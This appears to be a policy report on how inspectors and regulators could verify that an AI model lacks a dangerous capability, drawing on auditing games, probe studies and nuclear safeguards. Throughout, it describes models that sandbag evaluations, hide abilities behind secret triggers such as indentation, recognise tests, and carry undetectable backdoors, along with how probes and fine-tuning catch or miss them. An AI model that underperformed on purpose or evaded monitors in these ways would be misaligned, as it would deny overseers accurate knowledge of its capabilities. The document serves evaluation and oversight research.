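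If a provider trained 20 similar versions of a model and released the one with the lowest score on a test of a dangerous capability, such as hacking, part of that low score would probably be luck, and the model would look safer than it is. The inspector should ask for the scores of all the versions and retest the released one on new tasks.

Inspectors can't find a system they don't know about by comparing answers. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that ChatGPT users didn't have, so an inspector could have found a perfect match on ChatGPT without learning anything about that model. Inspectors have to look for such systems in computing records, lists of internal models and interviews with staff.

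### Comparing the test with the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that could detect when it was being tested. According to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*, the cars' software could identify an emissions test and cut emissions so that the cars appeared to meet the limits. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had such software.

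Routine official tests did not reveal the problem. In spring 2013, researchers at CAFEE, an engine research centre at West Virginia University, tested three diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road (CAFEE timeline, 2019). Their client, a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions. In the laboratory, Volkswagen's software kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

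California's regulator then made the cars' control systems behave in the laboratory as if they were on the road. Driving Line, a motoring site, reports that the cars emitted less when cold than when warm, the opposite of what engineers would expect. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating on 3 September 2015, more than two years after the first road tests.

An inspector can borrow both methods by using logs to help measure a model in ordinary use and by making tests look like ordinary use. Programming is a good place to start because customers ask for it constantly and software can check many of the results. If a model completed 60% of a certain kind of programming task for customers but only 50% of comparable tasks in the inspector's tests, the gap would need an explanation. With about 390 tasks in each group, the inspector would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

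A model may perform better in customer logs than under test for innocent reasons. Customers may choose easier tasks, give clearer instructions or have better tools. The inspector can rule out some of these causes by rerunning logged tasks under test with the same tools and instructions. If the gap remains, the inspector has good reason to suspect sandbagging or a substituted model, and can then check whether the tested model is the deployed one and fine-tune it to reveal hidden capabilities.

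Replaying real tasks also makes the test harder to recognise. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra. The model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, far less often than in Apollo's specially built scenarios. Another model, asked to pick the genuine session from each pair, chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. But replays still leave clues. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages of a conversation, models' judgements about whether it was real depended on which model had written the original.

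Matching results in tests and in normal use are much weaker evidence against cheating for a model than for a car. A car produces exhaust on every journey, so researchers can measure it on any road, but a model's logs may contain no full answer to a dangerous request to compare with the test. A model like Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises, could match its deployment record on every other task. A model that needed a secret trigger to reveal an ability would perform equally badly in tests and in deployment until somebody used the trigger.

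## What does access to weights and internals add?

Oak, the model in the UK's auditing games that underperformed only on hacking exercises, failed when its tool descriptions used the usual four-space indentation and did its best when they used two spaces. A tester who could only send prompts would be very unlikely to try changing the indentation. An inspector with the weights doesn't need to guess the trigger, because they can train the model further, read its internal activations or change those activations while it runs.

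*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the first full case for giving outside auditors access to a model's weights and internals. Auditors can't test every possible input, but if they understood the model's internal computations, they could predict how it would respond to whole classes of input. They could therefore find evidence that the model lacks a capability, as well as evidence that it has one.

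The weights also make it easier to search for dangerous prompts. With them, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the chance of a particular answer. A program can use the gradients to find strings of apparent gibberish that no person would have typed. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, were first developed this way on openly available ones.

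When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on black-box access. The European Commission can now demand weights, and researchers have tried the main white-box methods on models built to mislead testers. These methods find things black-box tests miss, but nobody appears to have understood a large model well enough to rule out a capability by studying its computations.

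### Training the model further

A little further training can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed, so an inspector can use it to test for them. In the auditing games, Taylor and colleagues describe a way to do this with only one worked example.

1. The testers choose a question that the model struggles with and get a correct solution from a stronger model.
2. They train the suspect model on that one solution, over and over.
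3. They test the model after each round of training.
4. They keep the version with the highest score.

This procedure recovered the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, and it brought out more in Oak than the red team had hidden. Oak's secret trigger raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 percentage points, while training raised it by 35. An inspector therefore can't treat the whole increase from training as evidence that a provider hid something.

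Some of the increases did not reflect ability. Most models scored close to 100% at noughts and crosses after training on a single game, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves. Inspectors should use tasks that a memorised example can't solve. They should also retest the highest-scoring version on new questions, because the highest of many scores is probably inflated by luck.

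A model can also keep a low score because the inspector trained it badly, which is the more dangerous mistake. Casper and colleagues note that developers often spend weeks or months refining their fine-tuning settings, so auditors would save a lot of time by using the developer's code. An inspector can check the training procedure by hiding a known ability behind a password in a copy of the model and seeing whether the training recovers it. If the ability stays hidden, a low score on the real test is very weak evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Recovering it is encouraging but not conclusive, because abilities hidden behind passwords may be unusually easy to recover.

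### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about what the model is doing. To build one for deception, the testers in the auditing games told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, and followed the instruction with a true or false statement. They recorded the activations and trained the probe to tell the honest instruction from the dishonest one. They then ran the probe on the model's activations during the capability tests and compared its scores with those from ordinary conversations.

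The probes worked best on Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks. They gave it high deception scores on many tests, and the scores fell when the researchers later supplied its trigger. However, the testers didn't trust the probes enough to change their verdict that Cedar was honest.

The testers had good reasons to doubt the probes. Baobab and Oak overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off the probes. Maple looked deceptive only because the testers had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations. One probe scored Oak no higher when it was sandbagging than when the researchers had unlocked it. The testers caught that failure by telling Oak to underperform and noticing that the probe's score did not rise. An inspector should run the same check before relying on any probe.

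After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features that people can often interpret. They found some suspicious features this way, but it was unclear whether the testers could have used them without wrongly flagging honest models.

Auditors could also use a probe to look for dangerous knowledge itself. Casper and colleagues give a political example, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations which the user had said, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of neutral answers.

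An inspector could try this with Kalamang by training a probe to predict whether a sentence is about fishing. If the probe fails on sentences that the model has read, the model probably doesn't understand them, but this evidence is limited because the knowledge may take a form that this kind of probe can't detect. If the probe succeeds, the model may still be unable to translate the sentences, because recognising one word might be enough for the probe to work. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

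### How much is more access worth?

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares the value of deeper access with that of more data and more computing power. The researchers trained probes for three audit tasks and ran every combination of resources 64 times. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the size of the probe. The lowest level of access was the model's output. Higher levels added the probabilities behind that output, then the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

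**Measuring unfairness.** Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between their average predictions for two groups of people, and the auditor had to estimate each gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more of them.

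This result gives some support to an argument Google made to the EU in 2021. According to Casper and colleagues, who call the claim unsubstantiated, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as checking inputs and outputs, than accessing its source code. That may be true for a fairness gap, but the other two tasks gave very different results.

**Detecting manipulated answers.** The auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different one. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers that gave yes-or-no answers. Probes that saw only the answers scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and neither more queries nor a larger probe helped.

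Adding the raw score behind each answer raised the result by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the average to about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it still carries information about the query that later layers have lost. Once the auditor had deeper access, more queries also helped, up to about 100 per model.

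Outputs alone were useless here because a "yes" doesn't show which question the model answered. A language model's reply contains far more information about the question, so an inspector can catch some substitutions by comparing text. Goyal and colleagues argue that deeper access makes cheating harder because a developer would have to fake consistent activations across several layers rather than change one answer.

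**Detecting lies.** The last task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, some instructions told the model to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model, after such an instruction, wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The table shows the average scores, on the same scale.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
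| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 30 times as many transcripts and no access to internals. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, and a much larger probe helped only a little. With only the text of the replies, the best score was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral, and full access added 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A rule that gave auditors one layer of every model would therefore work better for some models than others.

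The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. One of these new kinds closely resembles sandbagging, because the model, under pressure related to possible harm, chooses a different answer than it would in neutral conditions. On these lies, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing.

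Deeper access worsened the scores on these lies, and training on more than about 560 transcripts worsened the scores on most new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the lies in the training set. This is a serious problem for an inspector looking for sandbagging, because training a good probe would require examples of the model sandbagging of its own accord, and an inspector who already had those would hardly need the probe.

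None of the three tasks tested whether a model lacked a capability, and none used logs from a deployed service. The relative value of access and data could be quite different for a test of hacking ability. The experiments do show that more access doesn't always help and that the right amount depends on the question.

Goyal and colleagues describe another contest, a 2025 auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in which a team with the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study in which white-box probes for deception were only slightly better than black-box ones.

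### Changing activations while the model runs

An inspector can also intervene in the model's calculations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes several ways to do this. One uses a steering vector, a fixed pattern that pushes the model towards some behaviour, such as caution, when added to its activations. The inspector adds the vector and measures how the model's answers change. In concept erasure, the inspector removes the pattern associated with a concept and checks whether the model still behaves as before.

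An inspector looking for a hidden ability might find the pattern in the model's activations that distinguishes refusals from helpful answers, subtract it during a test and see whether the score rises. Angell and colleagues altered activations in a similar way to make rare harmful answers easier to count.

A more aggressive method uses an algorithm to search for the change in activations most likely to produce a dangerous answer. Casper and colleagues call this a latent space attack and report that image-recognition models that withstand these attacks have tended to withstand malicious inputs too. If changing a language model's activations directly can't make it give a dangerous answer, that is better evidence that it lacks the capability than many failed prompts would be.

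However, tampering can put a model into a state that no prompt would cause. An inspector who gets a dangerous answer this way should check whether a prompt or light fine-tuning can also produce it. The inspector also has to limit the size of the changes, because a large enough change could force almost any output, and it isn't obvious where the limit should be.

The simplest intervention is to add random noise to the activations. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting its deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues tried this only after the auditing game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They thought that, with great effort, it might have come close to the results of fine-tuning, but that it would also have flagged honest models. One possible reason is that noise brings out abilities that ordinary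 prompts don't. If so, noise would be a flawed test for sandbagging but useful to an inspector who only wants to find the model's best score.

Inspecting the weights also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in certain simple kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger that no efficient test can find, even with the weights. The proof assumes that some mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

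### Can a developer build the absence in?

A developer can try to keep a dangerous capability out of a model, or remove it, and then let an inspector check the result. Filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject before training. Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove its knowledge of the subject. An inspector can test either method by fine-tuning the model on text about the subject and measuring how much text it takes for the model to gain the capability.

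Filtering generally holds up better under this test. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares it with RMU, a leading unlearning method that steers the model's activations on the forbidden subject towards a random pattern. In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the removal of whole documents took 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, and undoing the removal of individual words and parts of words took 13 times as much. The advantage of filtering also grew with model size.

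Unlearned models also recovered faster, with errors that fell steeply almost as soon as the new training began, while filtered models improved more gradually. An inspector could treat a sudden recovery as a clue that the knowledge was still in the weights.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. According to the paper, a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little, but good training data would probably be the greater obstacle because collecting it could take experts and tens of thousands of dollars.

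Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering much easier to undo. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text most related to it. A model with about a billion weights, trained on the rest, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The two studies used different models and tests of recovery, so a regulator can't treat either figure as a general measure of how much training it takes to undo filtering.

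Glarou and Jaggi tested whether a developer could do better by suppressing the subject throughout training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model then needed to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Individual tokens filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression |
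|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did. It had little effect on general ability but caused some loss in biology, the subject closest to the suppressed knowledge. The benefit grew with model size, which is promising, but all these models are far smaller than the ones that regulators worry about.

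Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about sixteen books' worth of text, or about 0.01% of the model's training data. Suppression means that relearning requires more training, but doesn't prevent it. When the researchers continued the attack, the suppressed model eventually did as well on medical questions as a model whose training data had individual tokens filtered out, though it still did worse than the model whose training data had only been filtered by document.

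A relearning test is still useful for an absence claim because it helps measure the budget B that the claim has to state. If the model stays below the threshold after training on a given amount of expert text, the inspector can count the cost of that text and training towards B. The result covers only the data and settings tried, so the inspector should use the best available. An unfiltered model for comparison also helps. Glarou and Jaggi could train one at each size, but few developers would pay to train a frontier model twice.

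An inspector should also search the training data for the kinds of document the developer claims to have removed. Casper and colleagues call this kind of access "outside-the-box". The search can reveal a careless filter, but finding nothing doesn't prove the model lacks the knowledge, because the model may have learned much of it from documents on related subjects.

Filtering also works better for specialised facts than for skills like hacking, which is hard to filter out while keeping the programming skills it depends on. A user may also be able to put the missing facts back without training the model further. In the Kalamang example, the model's training data contained almost none of the language, but its score rose sharply once someone put a grammar book in the prompt. A filtered biology model might similarly regain the missing capability with a search tool.

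### The case against handing over the weights

Developers have good reasons to limit deep access. Anyone who steals the weights gets the whole product and can remove its safeguards. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the risks of each kind of access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, which covered outside evaluators of closed models rather than government regulators. The ratings are rough judgements but give a useful picture of what worries developers.

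One assessment rated the risk of theft as high when evaluators can read the weights. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Ordinary queries carry a medium risk, because a competitor can train a copy on a model's answers. Restricting inspectors to an API therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Permission to change a model received the worst ratings overall. An intruder with that access could remove safety training or plant a trigger that affected every later user. Inspectors need the same permission for their best test, fine-tuning, but they can work on a separate copy and delete it afterwards. An intruder might still misuse the copy, but couldn't use it to corrupt the model customers use.

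The inspectors' own security is another weak point. Tlaie and Farrell list threats ranging from an evaluator who leaves a password in an unprotected file to a government that breaks into the evaluator's computers. A regulator holding weights from several companies would be a more attractive target than any one of the companies, and would probably have a smaller security budget.

Trade secrets are a more ordinary problem, because inspectors would learn how a company trains its models and might later work for a competitor. Casper and colleagues point out that companies already run this risk with their own staff, whom rivals regularly try to recruit. Financial auditors handle similar secrets under confidentiality clauses, training and conflict-of-interest rules. Tlaie and Farrell recommend similar rules for AI evaluators but warn that these rules must not weaken whistleblower protections.

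Most of these objections apply most strongly to giving inspectors their own copy of the weights, which inspectors rarely need. Inspectors can fine-tune a model, run probes and change activations on the developer's machines through an interface that never releases the weights. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. The interface needs careful design, because some internal values could help an attacker reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal in which auditors write their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one.

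Inspectors could get the fullest access by working at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work, but in 2025 they thought compulsory visits would have to wait until AI had a comparable international body, because governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Until then, they recommended voluntary visits, like those of the investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. Sending European inspectors to an American company against its wishes would be much harder.

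Secure enclaves could make remote inspection safer. They are protected areas of a processor that hide data even from whoever runs the machine, so a developer could send encrypted weights without letting the inspector copy them. Tlaie and Farrell thought enclaves were the most promising way to protect weights during remote tests, but said in 2025 that nobody knew whether they could handle models with billions of weights. The TEE.fail attack has since shown that someone with physical access can defeat some enclaves, so the developer would still have to trust the inspector if the enclave were in the inspector's office.

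A slow network connection is a cheaper safeguard against theft of a model's weights. Tlaie and Farrell recommend isolating the test network and limiting how much data can leave it. At ten kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about three years, but inspectors could still send out their scores and notes.

Some safeguards would make the inspection less reliable. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review evaluators' queries for suspicious patterns, and that both sides keep and review records of each session. Those records would help trace a leak, but they would also show the developer what the inspector was testing, which is why the European Commission can have such logging switched off. An independent body could instead hold the records under seal and open them only if there were good reason to suspect a theft.

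## What standard of proof could a regulator use in place of certainty?

No log sample, capability test or examination of weights can prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so a regulator has to decide how much evidence is enough. Courts, which also have to judge disputed events without certainty, convict only when the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, but decide most civil claims in favour of whichever side is more likely to be right. A regulator could likewise require stronger evidence that a capability is absent where a mistake would do more harm.

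### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Auditors take most of what a company tells them on trust at the lowest level, but assume the company may be trying to deceive them at the highest. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors assume about honesty | Example of a conclusion | Cost |
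|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of the model, with filters on or off | The company's statements are true | In three weeks, auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of test logs, computing records, staff interviews | The company is not actively deceiving them, and what they sampled is typical | Auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | $1 million or more |
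| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to every model, training data, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | Their monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company may use any known way of cheating | The company has kept to limits on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Several million dollars a year |

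Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and say the most advanced should reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

The levels mainly measure how well auditors could catch a dishonest company. Of the four example conclusions, only AAL-1's is about what a model can do, and it reports an unsuccessful search. Deeper access helps with elicitation, and AAL-2 auditors are also supposed to investigate sandbagging. But even a company that hides nothing may not know how to elicit everything its model can do.

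A regulator should therefore state the elicitation budget alongside the assurance level. A reader would learn much more from "AAL-2, after $200,000 of elicitation by a team that included professional hackers" than from "AAL-2" alone.

### Making the provider argue its case

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission generally needs evidence of a breach or a serious risk before it can restrict a model. A regulator with different powers could make the provider argue that the capability is absent and then attack the argument. The procedure might work like this:

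1. The provider writes down the absence claim, including the task, threshold and budget, and lists its assumptions.
2. It hands over its evidence, including results that count against the claim.
3. The regulator's experts pick the weakest assumption and try to break it, for example by building a better harness or fine-tuning the model on better data.
4. If they succeed, or the provider cannot answer a serious objection, the regulator treats the model as having the capability.

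Developers have already let unresolved doubt count against their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra.

Several groups support parts of this approach. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers justify the assumptions behind their tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo is concerned with models that secretly work against their developers, but the same method would suit claims about hacking or biology. Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do, and that an independent body should settle disputes.

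METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show roughly how this works in practice. Anthropic writes the argument, and METR judges, among other things, whether the evidence is adequate. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out of the report. Readers therefore had to rely partly on METR's word. A regulator should be able to demand the underlying results.

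A provider knows its model best, which is a good reason to make it write the argument, but it also has the strongest motive to select favourable evidence. The regulator could also set a standard that no evidence could meet, which would amount to a ban. The regulator should say in advance what tests and results would satisfy it.

Reversing the burden of proof would cost smaller firms a larger share of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost 6–12% of annual revenue for a company with $5 million in revenue, but about 0.01% for one with $5 billion. A small firm may also lack specialists who can write the argument and answer objections to it.

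The regulator could reduce this cost by basing its demands on the model's general performance. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Many small firms use older or weaker models, and a short comparison with a stronger model may be enough for those. A small firm with a frontier model would still need the full argument, since its model could do as much harm as a large company's.

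### How Iraq changed nuclear inspections

Brundage and colleagues based AAL-4 partly on arms control verification, because governments may one day need to check an AI agreement between the United States and China. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has the longest experience of this work, checks that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

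The IAEA distinguishes between correct and complete declarations. A country's declaration is correct if the listed material is where the country says it is, in the stated amounts, and complete if the country has listed everything. Before 1991, inspectors concentrated on correctness. They regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and their checks of the declared fuel raised no concerns. After the Gulf War, inspectors with new authority from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it carried out in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

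The IAEA then began to look systematically for undeclared material. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which countries provide more information and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. The agency now combines countries' declarations with its own measurements, environmental samples, satellite images, trade data and other sources.

Each year the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws a new conclusion about each country. If a country has the Additional Protocol in force and the IAEA has found no sign of diverted or undeclared material, the agency can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For countries with only the older comprehensive agreement, the conclusion covers declared material alone. New evidence can change either conclusion the following year.

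An AI regulator could use a similar pair of findings. The narrower finding would be that the models the provider disclosed stayed below the threshold in testing. The broader one would be that the regulator had also checked computing records, interviewed staff and found no sign of undisclosed models. The narrower finding could easily leave out the model that matters most, such as the internal one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

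Combining sources of evidence works well for finding something hidden. If three independent sources each have a 50% chance of revealing a secret training run, the chance that none of them reveals it is 12.5%. This calculation doesn't apply to a capability that nobody has learned to elicit, because it may leave no trace in the logs, the test results or the staff's memories, and all three sources would then fail for the same reason.

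The comparison also fails because inspectors can count nuclear material. At a plant that handles plutonium, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors have some idea of how large a discrepancy would matter. Regulators can't account for AI capabilities this way, because copying a model leaves the original intact, and the same weights can become more dangerous when somebody writes better software for them.

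Computing power is easier to count, and Brundage and colleagues recommend checking computing records for large training or inference runs that a company hasn't disclosed. But fine-tuning a model on a few million words takes so little computing power that it would probably fall within the margin of error.

### When a finding should expire

The IAEA's yearly schedule may be too slow for AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the ways people can use the model. If any of these conditions changes materially, they would downgrade or suspend the certificate until auditors have reviewed the change. They suggest checking slow-moving matters, such as governance, once or twice a year and using software to monitor the model's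 behaviour continuously.

Even if the provider changes nothing, outsiders may find better ways to use the model. Suppose its best score on a dangerous task is s, the threshold is t, and better methods double the score every D months. The finding then lasts:

months left = D × log₂(t/s)

If a model scores 10%, the threshold is 40% and the score doubles every four months, the finding would last eight months. These figures are invented. The doubling time is hard to estimate for a fixed model because improvements can come in jumps, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator therefore needs renewal triggers as well as an expiry date.

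| Trigger | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a new version or trains the model further | Rerun the most successful test methods on the new version |
| The provider adds tools, loosens its filters or lets customers fine-tune the model | Test the new set-up and include it in the budget |
| Someone publishes a method that greatly improves scores on a related task | Try the method on the dangerous task |
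| Someone steals or publishes the weights | Reassess the model without safeguards and after fine-tuning |
| A serious incident occurs, or an employee makes a credible report | Suspend the finding if the evidence bears on it, and investigate |
| Six months pass without any of these | Test again with the best current methods |

Brundage and colleagues mention several of these triggers, including releases, further training and incidents. The others follow from the ways tests have gone out of date. The six-month figure and the size of improvement that counts as large are both judgements. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has yet agreed how much a model's capability must change before auditors need to review it again.

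Retest triggers that are too sensitive could overwhelm the regulator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If that count is right, the regulator would need a quick way to decide which incidents affected a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability before it ordered full retests.

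### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can notice many of these changes as they happen. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what it had to remove.

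The evaluators cannot see customer data, which presumably includes conversations. If so, even the outsiders with the most access to Anthropic cannot search its customer logs for signs of a capability. Model architecture is also off limits, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share details given a strong enough reason.

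Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

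OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will be able to use at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. It will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

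Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, and the evidence supports him. OpenAI has called this a first phase and expects to deepen the relationships, so the terms may improve.

OpenAI's first assessments also focus on safeguards and on alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developer intends. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models try to undermine their developer's control and whether monitors would notice. These questions are important, but they concern a model's propensities, so reassuring answers would provide little evidence about whether someone could use the model to design a weapon.

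Continuous presence still has clear advantages over a single visit. The visitors who investigated the Hugging Face attack were still making important discoveries when their time ran out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught the problem behind the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can examine versions during training, see which tests the company drops, and return to a puzzling result the next day.

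Long-term evaluators may also become too friendly with the people they check, or worry about losing access. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay the auditors.

Anthropic compares the access it gives independent researchers to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responds that banks get whole teams with rotating staff, while six people at a frontier AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

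### What employees can reveal

Employees may know things that aren't in the logs, such as which tests the company abandoned or which unreleased model performs best. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, its non-public evidence included interviews with key employees, internal documents and written answers. An inspector could ask each of the company's testers what they would try with another month, and then try it.

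OpenAI's terms make such conversations difficult. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, though they can ask to add people to the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

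Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This may keep out rumours and misunderstandings, but the same rule applies when an employee contradicts the company's account. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues now fear the company will search their personal phones.

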